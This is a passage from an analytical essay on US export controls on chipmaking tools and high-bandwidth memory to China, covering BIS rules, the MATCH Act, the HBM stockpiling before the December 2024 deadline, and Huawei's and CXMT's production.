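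Two new foreign direct product rules dealt with offshore production. One covers the most advanced tools and applies to sales anywhere in China. The other covers a much longer list of tools but applies only to sales involving specially marked companies on the Entity List. Both apply to a foreign-made machine if it contains even one chip made with US tools, and BIS presumes that every chip qualifies. Lam's etch chamber from Malaysia therefore came under US law. In theory, as CSIS pointed out, the rules would also cover a Chinese machine made entirely of Chinese parts, though Washington cannot enforce them inside China.

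The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also responded to the wafer bridge. Its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a "red flag", a warning sign that a seller has to resolve before shipping. If a building is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, in a way that allows production across both, the seller must treat the two as a single advanced fab unless it can show otherwise. Previously, the government had the burden of proof.

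The rule does less to control tools that are transported by truck. A seller may deliver a machine to a warehouse, and the buyer needs no further licence to install it in the fab that the buyer named at the time of export. Installing it in a different fab could require a licence, but American officials could enforce that requirement only if they found out about the installation.

The countrywide limit began at the performance of the 2000i, according to CSIS, so a Chinese fab that counted as mature and was not on the Entity List could also still buy the older 1980i.

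### What Patel and Allen thought was missing

Patel and Allen discussed the package with ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider on the day it came out. Allen thought the rules were clearly stronger than those of October 2023 but too late, because China had already stockpiled so much. Patel was more critical. Apart from memory, they focused on three gaps.

*Allied exports.* The new foreign direct product rules exempt sales from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. US law therefore covers Tokyo Electron's shipments from Malaysia but leaves those from Japan to Japanese law. Patel expected the two governments to take months to adopt matching rules, which would give China more time to buy tools. Schneider thought Washington should have used its legal power over the allies' companies, whereas Allen stressed that controls work only if other suppliers join in. The exemption gives governments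 a reason to adopt equivalent controls and removes the incentive for Dutch and Japanese companies to move production abroad.

Speaking hours after the rule's release, Patel thought that companies such as Ultra Clean and MKS Instruments could still sell major parts of chipmaking machines to Chinese toolmakers that were not on the Entity List. The rule is somewhat stricter. Sellers need a licence for any item on the US control list that a Chinese company will use to build the specified tools. But the rule does not cover parts that are not on the list, and Patel and colleagues had already noted that nothing stopped the German company Zeiss from selling China the optics for EUV machines.

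Patel said that more than half of Huawei's chip companies were still not on the Entity List. An American official had told the *Financial Times* that the controls focused on advanced production, and another source said that some Huawei plants were not yet operating. Patel replied that fabs buy their machines before they make chips. TSMC would buy most of its 2 nm equipment in 2025 for chips due in 2026, so a government that waited for the chips would act after the purchases. Allen compared the policy to a criminal trial, where a suspect is innocent until proven guilty. He preferred the standard for security clearances, which an employer can withdraw on suspicion.

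Patel's point about timing is the most convincing of these criticisms, because even a fab that reports its plans honestly could finish most of its buying before BIS acts.

### The Affiliates Rule and the MATCH Act

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on a listed company to any business in which listed companies own at least half. The rule would cover new subsidiaries without BIS having to list each one, but it would not cover nominally independent companies. BIS suspended it for a year that November, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

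Congress is now considering a more drastic solution, the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in April 2026. The bill would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools. Freifeld reported for Reuters that a scaled-back draft that month still barred ASML's immersion machines from all of China. For these machines, the ban would end the distinction between advanced and mature fabs that *Wafer Wars* had objected to. It would also be written into law, so a future administration could not lift it alone.

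As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Allies would have 150 days to align their rules. The original bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators had already changed it to allow servicing with American permission.

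The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML already depends less on China than it did, and expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from there.

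### China's own tools

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own machines. BIS partly accepts this, since its December 2024 rule describes China funding domestic toolmakers in response to the restrictions. Schneider complained that Washington cuts off what China needs one piece at a time, which lets Chinese companies replace each piece before losing the next.

But China had wanted its own chip industry for decades before the controls, and imported tools also help it build one. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese fabs installing a domestic tool beside a foreign one and running the same experiments on both, so the domestic toolmaker can learn from the results. Stricter controls also do not appear to have brought faster progress so far. CSIS's industry sources said that Chinese companies were advancing more quickly in etching and deposition (adding thin layers of material)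 than in lithography, where the restrictions are oldest and tightest. Lithography machines are also the hardest to build, so this is only weak evidence that the controls work. Even so, the MATCH Act's sponsors targeted immersion lithography because China still could not make the machines itself, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*.

Maintaining the machines is easier than building them, and *Wafer Wars* predicted that China should be able to service all of its restricted lithography tools by about October 2025. That seems to have been wrong. A year after making the prediction, SemiAnalysis wrote that existing Chinese fabs could be "inoperable within six months" if the United States cut off foreign tools and servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines in Chinese fabs that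 they could no longer sell there, while American toolmakers are not allowed to. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* expects that China's two largest memory makers would lose production capacity if ASML suddenly stopped servicing their equipment. Chinese engineers may well handle routine repairs, but the fabs still seem to need ASML for other maintenance.

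## High-bandwidth memory and China's own AI chips

Even a Chinese fab with all the machines it needs can make only the logic part of an AI processor. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made in a different kind of factory. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 97% of HBM wafer production. Until December 2024, these companies could sell HBM to most Chinese customers.

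### How HBM works

Ordinary DRAM chips sit apart from the processor and exchange data with it through a fairly small number of wires on the circuit board. To make HBM, a manufacturer etches tiny holes through DRAM dies and fills them with metal. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals vertically, so the manufacturer can stack eight or more dies on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. A packaging company then places several stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with room for thousands of fine wires. Data moves much faster because it travels along so many wires at once, over a very short distance.

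Without fast memory, a processor running a language model spends most of its time waiting for data. HBM is also expensive. Wang's 2024 ChinaTalk analysis, *Export Controls and HBM*, attributed half the cost of an Nvidia H100 to its HBM and 40% to making the logic die and packaging the parts together.

### What the 2023 rules left open

In *Wafer Wars*, Patel and colleagues reported that China had stockpiled millions of units of HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in 2023, although no Chinese company was yet making large numbers of chips that could use it. They concluded that the memory had to be for Huawei's planned 7 nm processor, the next in its Ascend series. This was a guess by elimination, but Huawei's later Ascend 910C did contain memory from the two Korean companies.

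Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's 7 nm capacity at nearly 20,000 wafers a month, enough for millions of AI processors a year even at a 50% yield. If they were right, Huawei would run short of memory before it ran short of logic dies.

China could also try to make its own HBM. "Wafer Wars" estimated that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, would get more than $7 billion of chipmaking tools, which was more than Micron would spend on the same technology. The October 2023 rules did not cover tools for DRAM, through-silicon vias or hybrid bonding. Hybrid bonding joins dies through copper pads instead of solder and will probably be important for future HBM.

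### Redefining advanced DRAM

CXMT could buy so much partly because its process seemed to fall just outside the 2022 limit of an 18 nm half-pitch. When BIS set that limit, CXMT was moving from a 19 nm process to a 17 nm one, Evertiq reported. The company later said its 17 nm process was closer to 18.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules*.

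In October 2023 BIS changed how companies had to calculate half-pitch. Patel and colleagues wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the new method made CXMT's process unrestricted, even though the company hadn't changed how it made its chips. CXMT then renamed the process again, to 19 nm. Patel and colleagues hinted that Applied Materials, which had earned over $3 billion from CXMT, might have lobbied for the change, but their only evidence was that it suited both companies so well.

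In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch test for advanced DRAM with two physical measurements. A chip now counted as advanced if its memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

The first limit is almost the same as the old one for ordinary DRAM. A standard cell has an area of six times the half-pitch squared, so at 18 nm it measures 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.00194 square micrometres. But the new test also covers more compact designs. DRAM makers have long wanted a cell of only four times the half-pitch squared, which at 20 nm would measure 0.0016 square micrometres. It would count as advanced under the new test but not under the old rule.

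CXMT presented a new type of DRAM transistor with an 18 nm half-pitch at an industry conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules*. Patel called this a public demonstration of a violation, but a research paper does not show that CXMT was manufacturing the design.

The density limit applies to stacked memory. A 16-gigabyte HBM stack holds 128 gigabits on roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre, which is four times the limit.

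BIS said it wanted to prevent future workarounds without changing whom the controls affected at the time. According to TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025), BIS went further within weeks, announcing an update on 15 January 2025 that covered all of CXMT's processes, including an older one already in mass production, and American suppliers began withdrawing their staff from CXMT's fabs.

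### The limit on HBM sales

The December 2024 rule also restricted HBM itself, using a new measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

A seller needs a licence to ship HBM to China if its bandwidth density is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. BIS measured density instead of bandwidth so that chip designers could not get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks. It presumes that it will deny licences for sales to Chinese companies. The limit also applies to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule.

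HBM2E, the generation that Samsung was selling to China, is well above the limit. Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight HBM2E stacks with a total bandwidth of about 3.2 terabytes per second, or about 400 gigabytes per second per stack. Dividing by 110 square millimetres gives about 3.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

A licence exception covers stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, the figure CSIS gives as the threshold for the control itself. The older HBM2 can qualify, since a typical stack delivers 256 gigabytes per second from about 92 square millimetres, a density of 2.8. But the seller must be based in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip, and ship straight to the packaging site. The finished chip must also stay below the limits for AI processors. If a Chinese company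 does the packaging, it has to send the chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks and investigates if more than 1% are missing.

The rule does not apply to HBM that is already attached to a processor, which is why Nvidia could keep selling the H20. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that several Taiwanese companies used this exemption to smuggle Samsung HBM into China by loosely attaching it to very simple processors, so that buyers could remove the memory and use it elsewhere.

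BIS also restricted tools that etch the deep, narrow holes for through-silicon vias, one of the gaps in the 2023 rules. It still did not restrict hybrid bonding tools.

### A month's notice and an unlisted champion

BIS announced the HBM control on 2 December 2024 but did not require companies to comply until 31 December. In the ChinaTalk discussion he published with Welch, Schneider predicted that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays.

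Patel thought the delay was meant to help Samsung sell its stock. Nvidia could sell its restricted AI chips outside China, but Samsung couldn't as easily find other buyers for its HBM2E, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted it. Patel estimated that China bought about 30% of Samsung's HBM, while Wang put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at 20%. Wang estimated that Chinese AI chips used 1% of the world's HBM in 2024. By these estimates, Samsung was selling China far more HBM than Chinese companies were putting into chips, which suggests that most of it went into storage.

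Patel also objected that neither CXMT nor Huawei's HBM subsidiary was on the Entity List. Allen found the omission baffling because the United States was banning foreign HBM but had not listed the Chinese company most likely to produce a substitute.

In his later analysis for CSIS, Allen argued that CXMT was not listed because toolmakers did not want to lose its orders. It had expanded from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. He also cited an unconfirmed report that Japan had argued strongly against listing it. Grunewald and Akula likewise blamed Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China.

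BIS did list XMC, which CSIS describes as Huawei's main partner for making HBM, but let it keep buying older equipment. Sellers have to notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that XMC is not using the equipment for advanced chips. CSIS doubted that these conditions would stop XMC from buying equipment for ordinary chips and later using it for HBM.

### Samsung's memory and TSMC's dies

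Schneider was right about the holidays. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) estimated that Samsung had sold China 11.4 million HBM stacks directly, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. Its total, including other suppliers and routes, was 13 million.

Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Akula attribute 6 million stacks to earlier purchases from Samsung by Huawei and Baidu, and another 7 million to the final month. The research group Epoch AI says China stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Its calculations use 13 million and assume that 80% went to Huawei. These figures may well come from the same original estimate, so their agreement does not make them much more reliable.

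If they are roughly right, the month's delay seriously weakened the controls. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs before any manufacturing losses, more than the roughly 805,000 Ascend processors of all kinds that Huawei shipped in 2025. Immediate enforcement would not have prevented the earlier purchases, though. Reuters had reported in July 2024 that HBM controls were likely, and Chinese companies were already stockpiling by early August.

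Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through another company for about $500 million. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies were enough for about 1.45 million processors, close to the 1.6 million that the stockpiled memory could supply.

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what China could manufacture on its own. Huawei got the TSMC dies because of poor enforcement, since selling them to Huawei was already illegal. It got the HBM mostly because the controls on it came too late.

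### When the stockpile ran down

By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that memory had replaced logic as the bottleneck. They expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of the year, more than twice the figure in *Wafer Wars*, but thought Huawei would run out of foreign HBM at about the same time. China's position in trade talks supported this view, since its negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

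SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. It wrote that Huawei's production would fall without smuggling.

Instead, it seems to have nearly doubled. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Processor | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
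|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably made by CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The SemiAnalysis forecast was close for processors with Chinese HBM, but it did not include Huawei's decision to build half its processors without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed that option as unsuitable for leading language models.

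Huawei divides the work of running a model between two chips. It designed the 950PR to process the user's prompt. The model can process all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip reads the parameters once for many tokens and slow memory delays it less. The 950DT writes the answer one token at a time, which requires much faster memory. Reading a 70-gigabyte model takes the 950PR about 44 milliseconds per token, compared with 17.5 for the 950DT, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

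The slower memory is probably LPDDR, a type of DRAM common in phones, and CXMT makes a lot of it. If so, the DRAM tools that the 2023 rules left unrestricted are now helping Huawei make AI chips, though through LPDDR rather than the HBM that *Wafer Wars* warned about.

Huawei also had to adapt to losing TSMC. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while those in the 950 series measure about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yields at SMIC. At the defect rate that SemiAnalysis's sources reported for SMIC in 2023, about 39% of the larger dies would work, compared with 57% of the smaller ones.

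Counting processors also overstates Huawei's strength. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. More than a third of Huawei's processors depend on foreign HBM that it can no longer buy legally.

The control seems to be limiting Huawei, but it is hard to say by how much. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would take more than 40 million stacks, three times the entire stockpile, and Samsung might not have had that many to sell during a worldwide memory shortage. The control probably had little effect on Huawei in 2025, when it still had plenty of stockpiled memory, and began to limit it in 2026.

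### CXMT's progress

The length of the shortage depends mainly on CXMT. At the end of 2024 Wang placed it six to eight years behind the leaders, because it had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2, which Samsung had been making since 2016. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that by June 2026 CXMT was working on HBM3 but still struggled to produce eight-die stacks reliably.

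SemiAnalysis estimates that only 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Taller stacks are harder to assemble. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70% success rate for eight layers implies about 95.6% per layer, so a twelve-layer stack would survive only 59% of the time.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce that the company's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in CXMT's listing prospectus. They estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025.

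Estimates of China's HBM output in 2026 vary widely as a result. Grunewald and Akula expected enough HBM for about 600,000 AI processors, at least twice the earlier SemiAnalysis forecast, though they called their figure highly uncertain. Smuggling adds to China's supply. Wang and colleagues believe some Chinese companies still get HBM3 through offices or partners in other countries.

They expect government pressure to raise CXMT's HBM production to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, which uses these figures, calculates that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply would shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. The extra memory would let Huawei build many more processors. But Epoch AI expects each to fall further behind Nvidia's because SMIC cannot match TSMC's newer processes, with Nvidia's advantage in computing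 power per gigabyte of memory growing from about 3 times to 9 over the same period.
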